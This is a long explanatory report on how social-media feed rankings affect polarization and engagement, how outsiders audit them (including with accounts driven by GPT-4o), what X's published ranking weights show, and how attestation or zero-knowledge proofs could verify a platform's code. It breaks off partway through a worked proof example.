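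This is a good reason not to treat the 2020 results as proof that ranking is harmless. The explanation is incomplete, because people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated on average, and may differ from everyone else in other ways. Adjusting for such differences left the results much the same, but adjustment cannot cover unmeasured traits, such as a wish for control. If the explanation is right, a company that adopts a better goal should expect slow results among its existing users.

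### Taking hostile posts out

While a chronological feed changes everything at once, Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they thought most likely to divide people. A language model checked each political post on X for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. After three days of ordinary use, a browser extension changed some people's feeds for a week. In one trial it moved flagged posts far down the feed, and in the other it added more of them. The two trials were completed by 1,256 people.

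People who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 4.1. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler. Chance is a less likely explanation because the two changes had opposite effects of similar size. Anger during use changed by about 5 points out of 100 in each direction, but the researchers detected no lasting effect on emotions.

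Neither change had a statistically significant effect on how much people used X, but the trials were too small to rule out a loss for a company. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw and reposted 0.46%, compared with 4.96% and 0.74% in the control group. These differences could be due to chance, but a company would consider them large if they were real.

Another experiment did find a drop in engagement. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. According to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), 742 users took part. They spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. They also wrote fewer toxic posts and moved some of their time to platforms where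 the extension hid nothing.

Some of the same researchers then tested whether such a filter is good for mental health. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) enrolled 1,394 people and analysed 664. For six weeks, the extension hid any post or comment on Facebook, X or Reddit that Jigsaw's software predicted at least a third of readers would call toxic. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no effect, so gaps in the feed do not explain the result.

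Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the researchers think this is the main reason for the harm. Removing a friend's rude post also removes news of that friend. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics. The political posts that the filter removed also came mostly from the user's own side. The researchers suggest that platforms put a warning on toxic posts and let people decide whether to open them.

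I would be surprised if a filter that worked only on desktops had an effect this large, and the effect is hard to reconcile with Stray's null result for wellbeing.

Ranking hostile posts lower in that study left wellbeing almost unchanged. Hiding a post completely may have an effect that moving it down does not, and questions about symptoms may detect changes that questions about good spirits miss. The result may also be partly chance, since fewer than half of the people who enrolled are in the analysis. It needs repeating, but it is a reason not to assume that a less toxic feed makes people feel better.

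### Feeds that researchers built themselves

Bluesky lets outside developers write whole feeds, so researchers can know the goal of the ranking they use for comparison. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, William Brady of Northwestern University and ten colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to one of three Bluesky feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and one was chronological. The third reduced the reach of people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Brady submitted the study as a Registered Report, so reviewers judged the design before the experiment began.

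According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. People with the engagement feed came to think their network was more hostile to the other party. After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed.

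Those results support the idea that a calmer feed can be at least as pleasant, but they are weak evidence on whether people would use it less. Participants had to log in twice a day and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so someone who found her new feed dull could not just stop opening it. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may not generalize to other platforms.

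### Why the results differ

| Trial | People | Time with changed feed | Feelings between parties | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues, five rankings | 9,386 | 3 to 4 months by the last survey | Gap 1.5 degrees narrower | Down on Facebook and Reddit, up on X |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 727 | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | No clear change |
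| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | No change | Up |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No change | No clear change |

Differences in how much people were exposed to the changed feeds explain some of the variation. Piccardi and colleagues chose people with political feeds and told them to use X every day on a computer. These participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, and the extension removed about 91% of the flagged posts from view. In Stray's experiment, people spent an average of about 3 minutes a day on X, and many did not use it at all.

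The figures of 2.1 and 1.5 degrees also understate the difference between the two results. Piccardi's figure measures only warmth towards the other party. Stray's measures the gap in warmth between the two parties, and about half of the narrowing seems to come from people feeling less warmly towards their own side. A platform that wanted people to like their opponents more would count only the other half as progress.

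A week-long study may pick up a reaction that fades as people get used to the new feed, which seems to have happened with the change in anger. But it is too short to capture the process that Gauthier and colleagues describe, in which a ranking changes whom people follow and the new accounts then change their opinions.

The results also depend on which outcome is measured. X's ranking shifted views on Ukraine but not feelings about the parties, so a study that measured only polarization would have found no effect. People can also rate a feed's posts favourably when the feed leaves them with less accurate beliefs. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an online experiment in which 1,000 people saw feeds of three short posts. Of the five rankings tested, a personalised engagement ranking left people with the least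 accurate and most polarized beliefs, yet they rated its posts as more insightful. A three-post feed differs greatly from real use, but the result fits with Stray's finding that less polarization can come with a worse experience.

### When authors adapt

All of these trials changed what a few thousand people read but didn't change the incentives of the people who write the posts. Suppose a politician who writes angry posts has a million readers, and 100 of them are in a trial that halves the reach of such posts. She would lose 50 readers and never notice. If the platform made the change for everyone, she would lose 500,000, and her staff would probably rewrite her posts within weeks. When Facebook began rewarding comments in 2018, a Polish party complained that the new ranking had pushed it to post mostly negative messages.

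*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, points out that a new feed algorithm changes how people interact as well as how it affects each person individually. People whose posts became less toxic after the extension hid toxic ones would have made their friends' feeds slightly calmer. In the Bluesky experiment, by contrast, the engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared.

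Mummalaneni (2026) analysed an experiment that gave people on a social platform extra engagement. Most did not change their behaviour significantly, but some posted much more and spent much more time there. A new ranking may therefore affect the supply of posts mainly through a small group of people who care a great deal about their audience.

Stray and colleagues expect these responses to add to the benefits, because journalists and politicians would write more constructively to reach people. But they might also learn to score well on the classifier without being more constructive. The team had to drop Jigsaw's score for nuance because it mostly measured the length of a comment. If a platform had ranked everyone's posts by that score, writers would have discovered that long posts do well and filled the feed with padding. A campaign could likewise open every attack with a personal story to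 raise its score. Trials in which no writer knows about the ranking can't show how well its measures would work once writers try to exploit them.

A platform could learn more by changing the ranking for whole countries or regions at a time, so that most authors and their readers are in the same group. The estimate would be less precise because there would be fewer groups, and countries differ in other ways, but the test would include the responses that are left out of trials that assign users individually.

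### Whether a better goal has to cost engagement

The results contradict the claim that a benign goal always reduces engagement. Time on X rose under four of Stray's five rankings, and the rise was clear for two of them. Likes, shares and other actions on X rose too, which counts against the explanation that people stayed longer because they had to scroll further to find what they wanted. X's own ranking may not have been very good at holding desktop users' attention. When a company's current ranking is poor by the company's own standard, changing it can help both the company and its users.

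The paper's title, which describes reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", nevertheless overstates the result. Time spent on Facebook and Reddit fell, and hiding toxic posts reduced time spent and advertising. Effects that social scientists call small can also be very large for a business. Kuaishou kept a ranking change that raised watch time by 0.071%, and a manager applying the same standard would reject one that lowered time spent on Facebook by 6.5%.

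Some of that loss may be temporary. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell at first but recovered within three months. Some of the loss also comes from competition. In the experiment on toxic posts, people shifted part of their time to platforms without the filter, so a company that acts alone may lose users it would keep if its rivals had to do the same. This supports a common rule, if the benefit is large enough to justify one.

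The evidence of benefit is currently the weaker part of the case. The trials show that a ranking can make people slightly less hostile, but not that it makes them happier, and the mental-health trial suggests that a crude filter could make them feel worse. Members of Stray's team are now building open-source feeds for Bluesky and related apps through a project called GreenEarth. These feeds will reach people's phones and could run for years, but the people who choose them may already want a calmer feed.

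## Can outsiders infer a system's goal from what it shows?

Researchers who build their own feed know its goal, but outsiders who study Instagram or TikTok see only which posts appear and in what order. Many different goals can produce the same order. In the example of posts A and B, the platform ranked B first with a reply weight of 10, but any reply weight above 3.5 would have done the same. Someone who sees B above A therefore can't tell whether the platform counts a reply as four likes or a hundred.

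More data narrows the range of possible goals but may never reduce it to one. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about an agent's behaviour does not identify its goal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find that several goals often fit the behaviour equally well, even with unlimited data.

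Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every weight in a formula changes the scores but not the ranking. The ambiguity matters more when the possible goals are watch time and satisfaction, because the two lead to the same choices wherever the videos people watch longest are also the ones they like best.

### Testing where two goals disagree

Suppose a watch-time ranking and a satisfaction ranking disagree on 5% of pairs of videos. An auditor who samples 200 pairs will get about ten that help her identify which ranking the platform uses. Real feeds are also noisy, because filters and rules about variety move videos around. If each pair follows the platform's ranking 80% of the time, a watch-time system will match the watch-time order in about 160 of the 200 pairs, and a satisfaction system will match it in about 154. Chance typically shifts the count by about six, so the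 auditor could easily mistake one system for the other.

She would do much better with 200 pairs on which the rankings disagree. A watch-time system would then match the watch-time order in about 160 pairs, and a satisfaction system would match it in about 40. She would have to sample about 4,000 pairs at random to find those 200, so she should instead look for videos that people watch to the end and then regret.

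She could also create the disagreement herself. One set of accounts might watch videos with long build-ups and no payoff and press "Not interested" after each one, while a matching set watches the same videos and presses nothing. If both sets are then shown equally many such videos, the button has little effect compared with watch time.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under ideal conditions, an observer who can change an agent's surroundings at will needs only a few trials to learn as much about its goal as anyone could. Nobody outside TikTok can rearrange its catalogue, but researchers can vary what their accounts do. Le (2025) automated this with AutoLike, a program that learns which interactions steer TikTok's feed towards a chosen topic.

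Even a well-designed experiment tests only how the ranking responds to an account. It doesn't reveal the metric a company uses to decide which changes to launch, because outsiders can't see the changes it rejected.

### What the predictions would add

An infuriating post may top someone's feed because the platform gives replies a high weight, or because its model overestimates how likely that person is to reply. An auditor who could see the predictions could tell which explanation is right. Suppose post C has a predicted 40% chance of a like, 3% chance of a reply and 0.1% chance of a report, and it ranks above B. If the other weights are unchanged, the reply weight must be below 10.2. B ranks above A, so the weight must also be above 3.5, and more pairs would narrow the range further.

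In their September 2026 study of misinformation on X, Li and Gao prove that if a platform ranks posts by a weighted sum, only one set of relative weights fits the complete ordering of posts across all possible predictions.

Their simulation also suggests that the order of posts reveals little about the weights without the predictions. They tried 2,083 sets of weights, and 1,489 of them kept the posts in nearly the same order as X's published weights (a rank correlation of at least 0.95). In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5. In the simulation, the old and new orders had a correlation of 0.995, so an outsider comparing feeds might well have missed the change. However, the simulated ranker makes only four predictions, and the correlation across all posts can be high even when the few at the top change.

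An auditor who found a lot of misinformation in a feed could not conclude from this that anyone had meant to promote it. In the study's simulation, X's formula favoured low-credibility posts even though it contains no term for a source's credibility. It did so because more of the engagement with those posts comes from quick reactions. Among posts with the same total engagement, 33% of the combined replies, reposts and quotes on low-credibility posts were replies, compared with 46% on high-credibility posts.

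*Why am I seeing this?* (2025) gives more reason for optimism about outside inference. It reports recognising characteristics of a recommender with high accuracy from users' interactions alone. But recognising a type of recommender is easier than working out how much weight it gives a reply.

### Artificial accounts and real users

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet audit, using artificial accounts | Researchers control each account's history and behaviour | The accounts may behave unlike people, and the platform may ban them |
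| Data donation, in which users share their records | The behaviour is real | Researchers can't vary it, or see what the ranking passed over |
| Browser panel, in which an extension records volunteers' feeds | It records what real people see as they see it | It usually misses phones, and volunteers may be unusual |
| Paired feeds, ranked and chronological, for the same account | Both feeds belong to the same person | The feeds may draw on different posts as well as rank them differently |

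Sock-puppet audits offer the most control, but their results can be fragile. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, spent about nine person-months repeating earlier audits. They ran accounts in pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the account liked certain videos. Each account viewed 250 videos per session, for up to four sessions. Even accounts that behaved identically received very different feeds. The hashtags in those feeds were on average 10% similar, compared with 35% in an audit about three years earlier.

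The earlier studies found that following a creator influenced the feed most, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video for longer did. But the result depended on the measure. Judging by hashtags, watching randomly chosen videos for longer seemed to personalise the feed, but judging by the popularity of the recommended videos, it seemed not to.

The researchers then requested the accounts' records under European data-protection law. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the records contained no likes or follows. Records from ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website had the same gap, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. The apparently weak effect of likes and follows may therefore be due more to the website than to TikTok's goal.

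Using phones avoids that problem but takes much more work. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) reports on 323 experiments in which accounts viewed about 394,000 videos. According to Springer Nature Communities' *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers set up 21 new accounts a week on phones with disguised locations, then reset every phone to remove traces of the previous account.

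Donated data records users' real behaviour but gives researchers fewer ways to explain it. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) combined donated records with artificial accounts. According to Mosnar and colleagues, the paper estimated that only 30% to 50% of videos reflected users' interests and past interactions. The paper cautions that the donors may not represent TikTok's users. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), who also used donated TikTok data, say they did not aim to reverse-engineer the algorithm.

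### AI agents audit X

Scripted accounts can behave unrealistically, and researchers can't give a real person a different age to see how her feed changes. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve both problems with accounts run by a language model. The researchers wrote 14 personas using census data and surveys of political attitudes, and gave each persona 80 accounts on X. GPT-4o read every post and chose, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

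The 1,120 accounts were active from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. Each was scheduled to browse for about ten minutes eight times a day, half the time on the ranked For You feed and half on the chronological Following feed. Together they recorded more than 200,000 post impressions.

The researchers measured amplification, which is how much more often a kind of post appears in the ranked feed than in the comparison feed:

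amplification = (share of For You ÷ share of Following) − 1

Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the Following feed and were amplified by 39.2%, so they made up about 5.4% of For You. In the table, an asterisk marks results that chance could explain.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
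| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| From widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

A high amplification ratio can represent a small absolute change. Toxic posts had the highest ratio, but For You contained only about 1.5 more of them per hundred posts. Political posts had a much lower ratio but increased by more than five per hundred.

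X amplified right-leaning posts about equally for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. It did not amplify left-leaning posts for left-leaning accounts, so it was not simply giving people politics they agreed with. X may have favoured the right deliberately, or its model may have predicted more engagement with right-leaning posts in the weeks after Donald Trump's victory. It may also have had more right-leaning posts to choose from, because For You includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

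The design also varied what X could see about an account. For each persona, 20 accounts kept the original profile, and three other groups of 20 had a different age, gender or location while GPT-4o followed the same instructions. On average, these changes had no reliable effect. Within particular personas, the effects varied more than chance would predict and were sometimes in opposite directions. An audit that reports only averages could therefore miss discrimination against a particular group.

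The amplification figures depend partly on how GPT-4o behaved. If it opened the replies under offensive posts more readily when playing a left-leaning American, X might have learned to show those accounts more offensive posts, explaining part of the gap in toxic posts. The accounts were also new, and the instructions encouraged GPT-4o to act on at least one post in five. Epstein and colleagues' study of real users that autumn also found that X's ranking suited Democrats less well, though the study measured values, not toxicity. X has since updated its prediction model, so a repeat might produce different figures.

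### When a skew has several explanations

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, examined why Twitter's ranking appeared to favour the right. They reanalysed the paired feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the ranked feed for Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But these accounts also posted more agitating tweets and were more likely to get replies or reposts from Elon Musk, the platform's owner. After the researchers adjusted for these and other differences, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones, although left-leaning accounts still had a disadvantage.

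Among the 376 people in the main analysis, Musk's account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked feeds. Twitter might have been rewarding conflict, or favouring Musk and the people he talked to. Either could help the right without anyone choosing that as a goal. But the adjustment can't rule out a political motive, because boosting the accounts Musk replied to would also have been a way to favour the right.

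An audit before Germany's 2025 election had a similar limitation. For *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) had two artificial accounts follow 64 politicians, seven to nine from each party. Every half hour for four weeks, the researchers saved the first 35 posts in each feed. Members of the far-right AfD wrote 15.2% of the politicians' posts but accounted for 37.9% of politicians' appearances in the For You feed. The Greens wrote 23.3% of the posts and accounted for 5.2% of the appearances.

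AfD posts attracted more likes and reposts, which could explain some of the difference. But a model that included engagement, party and whether the account followed the author explained only about 7% of the variation in how often a post appeared. Prama and colleagues say that a more accurate model would require X's code and the data it uses.

### TikTok's reasons for showing a video

Researchers can test a platform's explanations more directly than its goal, because they know what their own accounts have done. TikTok, for example, gives users reasons why it recommended a video. When the feature launched, Social Media Today noted that TikTok says the reasons "may include" those listed.

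Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used artificial accounts to collect TikTok's stated reasons for recommending videos. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos the account received. The phrase "may include" allows TikTok to leave reasons out, but it doesn't justify giving this one, because comments that never existed can't have influenced the recommendation.

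Even accurate explanations would reveal little about the goal. "You liked similar videos" describes information the system used to make a prediction. That explanation could be true whether the system maximises watch time or satisfaction.

Since that test, researchers have developed better ways to check TikTok's controls. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes an audit of the mobile app that cloned artificial accounts, so that copies with the same history could use different controls. "Not Interested" worked, but the feeds often went back to showing unwanted content.

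Regulators have also begun to challenge the feed itself. In November 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announced a preliminary finding that the feed breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the finding concerns TikTok's failure to assess and reduce the risk of showing people one video after another about subjects such as sadness or body image. The finding does not establish whether TikTok's explanations have become more accurate.

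### Passing a known test

A platform that can recognise an auditor's accounts can show them a better feed than everyone else gets. New accounts that open the app every half hour are easy to spot. Similarly, Meta staff ran the Ad Library searches they expected Japanese regulators to run and deleted the scam ads they found. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists other ways to game an audit, including supplying a biased sample as evidence and giving fair-looking explanations for unfair decisions.

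*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) shows that an auditor who sees only the answers a platform gives her can't detect any manipulation that meets the required standard, so she certifies only those answers, not the platform's actual behavior. A second source of data helps, even an imperfect one. For a feed, auditors could compare what their accounts are shown with records donated by real users, though some difference would be normal because the two groups behave differently.

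Auditors can also check a platform's answers against what they already know. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyzes when an auditor can use prior knowledge to detect manipulated answers and when a platform can still fool her. It also describes how to set the threshold for treating an answer as suspicious.

Another defence is to hide which cases the auditor checks. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) does this with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up entries in a database without revealing which ones. The platform must commit to its answers for a large set of cases, and the auditor secretly checks a few.

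Suppose a regulator allows toxic posts in 5% of places in a feed, and the true figure is 8%. If the platform knows which 200 places the auditor will check, it can pass by replacing about six posts. If those 200 are hidden among 10,000 candidates, it has to replace about 300. But it still knows the candidates, so it could clean up only those and leave everyone else's feed at 8%.

These methods were designed mainly for models that give a fixed answer to each case, such as whether to grant a loan. A feed is harder to audit because the right answer depends on the user's history and on posts that may be only an hour old. A platform can also behave well during an audit and change its system afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that it is still an open question whether practical audits can withstand this kind of manipulation.

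### Bans and closed data

Platforms have good reasons to ban the automated accounts that researchers use, since propagandists and scammers use them too. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts during their study and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit. Morosini and colleagues gave their accounts human-like pauses and local internet addresses to avoid detection on X. They also worked with a law clinic, and cite a 2018 American court decision as allowing researchers to break platforms' terms of service. Researchers without such help may decide that the legal risk is too great.

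Official data channels are less risky but provide less information. According to Efstratiou and colleagues, YouTube has closed an interface that let researchers trace its recommendations. Other interfaces let researchers collect posts, but not find out which users the ranking system showed them to. European law lets approved researchers request more data, though Prama and colleagues doubted in 2025 that platforms would fully comply.

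Mosnar and colleagues want platforms to exempt legitimate research accounts from bans. Morosini and colleagues suggest that regulators run standard groups of AI agents, which would make results easier to compare and reproduce. Both proposals would make audits cheaper. But a platform has to know which accounts to exempt, and it could then give those accounts a better feed. Regulators would therefore still need accounts the platform doesn't know about, or records from real users, to compare with the official results.

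## What published code and cryptographic proofs establish

An auditor who can only watch a feed has to guess the formula behind it. A company could remove the need to guess by publishing the formula. X has gone further toward this than any other large platform, so its releases since 2023 are the best test so far of what outsiders can learn from code.

### X's releases from 2023 to 2026

Twitter published part of its ranking code in March 2023. No major platform had published its engagement formula before, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists a weight of 13.5 for a predicted reply. *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives weights of about 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with and about −369 for a report. Twitter revised the list of weights soon after the release, so accounts of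 the 2023 weights can differ and still be correct.

The release left out most of what produced the predictions. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, argued in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* that outsiders would also need the models' inputs, parameters and data, and would probably still have to audit the system. Elon Musk had promised regular updates, but they never came, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*.

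In January 2026 X released the code for a new system built around Phoenix, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) adapted from the Grok language model. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that Musk promised an update every four weeks, but the next major release came four months later, in May. In the document accompanying the May code, X (2026) stated that a post's score was still a weighted sum of predicted probabilities. The document listed 15 predicted actions but none of the weights. It also said that X had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning that engineers no longer chose which facts about a post the model should consider. But people at X still decide how much each action, such as a reply, counts in the score. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found a sum of 22 actions in the May code, with weights that engineers tune.

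The release of 13 August 2026 was much more informative. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that it included the production weights and the code that determines whether a post is visible. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes TechCrunch's estimate that the public code had grown 10 to 15 times larger.

### What the weights reveal

The table uses August weights from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the code, and *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, X user Mick's account of later changes to the code. The probabilities are invented.

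| Predicted action | Weight | Probability for one reader | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | +0.0200 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | +0.0200 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.05% | +0.0100 |
| Pressing "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.0216 |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% | −0.0117 |

These five terms add up to 0.0167. The formula uses the chance that this particular reader will like or report the post, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. The chance of a report is tiny, so the report term here subtracts less than the like term adds, even though its weight of 234 is 468 times the like weight of 0.5. Some users wrongly concluded from that ratio that one report cancels out 468 likes.

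The large weights are therefore a poor guide to what X values most. According to the published code, they also compensate for how common an action is, since a rare action needs a large weight to have any effect. People may block more often than they mute, which would explain why, in early December, a predicted block had a weight of −31.2 and a predicted mute −58.8, although blocking someone is the stronger rejection.

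Still, the weights show that X's formula is built to increase predicted engagement, with penalties for content that people are likely to reject. It rewards sharing a post and replying to it, and gives bookmarks no weight. It also adds 0.004 for each second the reader is expected to spend on the post. If the model predicts that time in plain seconds, five seconds would add the same amount as a 4% chance of a like.

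Published code can also correct imprecise descriptions of a change. 404 Media reported that X had multiplied the reply weight by 15 for posts by friends, a change that Nikita Bier credited with reducing ragebait. In the August code, X instead adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 for original posts when the reader and author follow each other. This raises the weight fourfold, to 20, though an earlier version may have worked differently.

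After computing the sum, X adjusts the score with several rules. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the reader follows. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%. X can also move one post from a little-known author up to around fifteenth place. These rules serve purposes that aren't visible in the weights, such as variety and giving newcomers a chance, so the weights alone show only part of X's goal.

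### What the weights leave out

Each contribution in the table is a weight multiplied by a prediction, and X has published only the weights. If the model underestimates the chance of a report, at 0.001% instead of 0.005%, the score rises by more than half, from 0.0167 to 0.0261, although the published weights are the same. If the model made that error mainly for posts from one side of politics, X would favour that side even though no line of code mentions politics.

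Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that people can run some of the systems themselves, but the model X released in May was a miniature with two transformer layers. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August code, lists several omissions, including the production model's parameters, the instructions given to the AI that labels posts, some of the cut-offs for filtering, and the ad auction. Withholding a spam filter's exact cut-offs is reasonable, because spammers would otherwise write posts that score just below them. But without a rule's cut-off, readers of the code can't tell whether it removes one post in a thousand or one in five.

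A reader of the code also has to trust that it describes the feed people actually get.

| What the reader has to trust | Why it is open to doubt |
|---|---|
| X's servers run this code | Outsiders can't see what the servers run |
| They run it with these settings | Mick found that one switch affecting the ranking was not in the public code |
| Every user gets the same treatment | The code can withhold posts from a fixed share of readers for experiments, though the published setting is zero |
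| The model learned from suitable data | X has not released the production model's training data |
| Nothing has changed since | X changed the "Not interested" weight four times between August and early December |

The missing switch matters because it controls a penalty on posts that fish for replies. In November X added labels for these posts, with this description: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." By early December the system was looking up the labels for the top 200 candidates. Mick thinks the penalty is probably active, since looking up the labels would otherwise be pointless, but he can't confirm it. X may therefore have done a good deal to stop rewarding reply bait, or it may only have written the code to do so.

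Outsiders can catch some discrepancies by testing rules that allow no exceptions. According to Mick, the only posts For You shows from people the reader doesn't follow are original posts. One screenshot of a stranger's repost would show that this rule was not operating as published. A thousand feeds without such a repost would show only that this rule holds and would provide no evidence about the reply weight.

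### The promised review and the visibility tool

On 15 July 2026, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase "with no exceptions" and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that X was running the published code. Ten days later he said both would happen the next month. IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任* (2026) pointed out that X had not named any auditors or explained how an audit would work.

The August release covered the For You feed, which is far from the entire codebase. As of early December, there was no public sign that the outside review had taken place. Without it, people have to take X's word on the point the review was supposed to settle.

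X lets users who have posted at least ten times in the past month download a file showing whether it has applied labels to their account or posts that might limit who sees them. The file is available from a settings page called "Under the Hood". *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company as wanting people to judge for themselves "whether a platform is limiting their reach".

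This could help someone whose audience has suddenly disappeared, because she can dispute a spam label. But a post can also reach few people because the model predicts that few will engage with it, and no label would record that. The file contains totals, not each post's score, and users can't check that it is complete because X compiles it. Researchers could learn more by collecting files from thousands of volunteers and comparing how often X labels different kinds of accounts. They would still have to find out whether the accounts with more labels had broken more rules.

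### Signed builds and trusted hardware

Software engineers have partial solutions for proving which code is running. A company can digitally sign a program, which shows who released it and that nobody has altered it since. It can also make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file. People can then check that the two files match by comparing their hashes, which are short fingerprints that change completely if a single character of the file changes.

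A reproducible build links the program to its source code, but the server might be running some other program. Remote attestation is meant to show which program the server is running. Some processors contain a secret key installed by the manufacturer. When the server loads a program into a protected area of memory, the processor computes the program's hash and signs it with the key. A user's phone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compare the hash with that of the published build. Apple has used this method since 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices. The devices send data only to servers whose software appears in a public log.

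For a feed, the attested package would have to include the weights, the switches and the model's parameters, since the hash covers only what the designers put into it. If the ranker read its weights from another machine after starting up, X could change them without changing the hash. The services that supply candidates, apply labels and insert advertisements would also need attestation.

The larger difficulty is that attestation normally protects a company's servers from other people, but here the suspect is the company itself, and its physical access to the servers is a serious advantage. In 2025, academic researchers published *TEE.fail*, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory using equipment costing less than $1,000. They recovered attestation keys from recent Intel systems, and anyone with such a key can sign a false statement about what a server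 is running. Attestation would still make cheating harder, because the company would have to carry out a deliberate and probably illegal operation rather than quietly change a setting. Attestation would be more convincing if an independent data-centre operator controlled the machines.

### Proving one ranking, step by step

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it carried out a calculation correctly while keeping some of the numbers secret. The proof doesn't depend on trusting the hardware. In 2023 Daniel Kang and colleagues, who develop such proofs for machine learning, proposed using them to check Twitter's ranking.

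Suppose a platform ranks posts using only likes and replies, weighted 0.5 and 5, and wants to prove that post A belongs above post B without revealing the weights or its model. It first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the weights and all the model's parameters. The commitment reveals nothing about them, but the platform can't later find different weights or parameters that match it. The platform also commits to the inputs: the reader's history and the two posts.

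Next, the platform writes the ranking as a long list of additions and multiplications. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so it scales up the decimals and rounds them. If it multiplies the weights by 10 and the probabilities by 1,000, the last few steps look like this:

| | Like: weight × prediction | Reply: weight × prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 5 × 40 | 50 × 4 | 400 |
| Post B | 5 × 60 | 50 × 1 | 350 |

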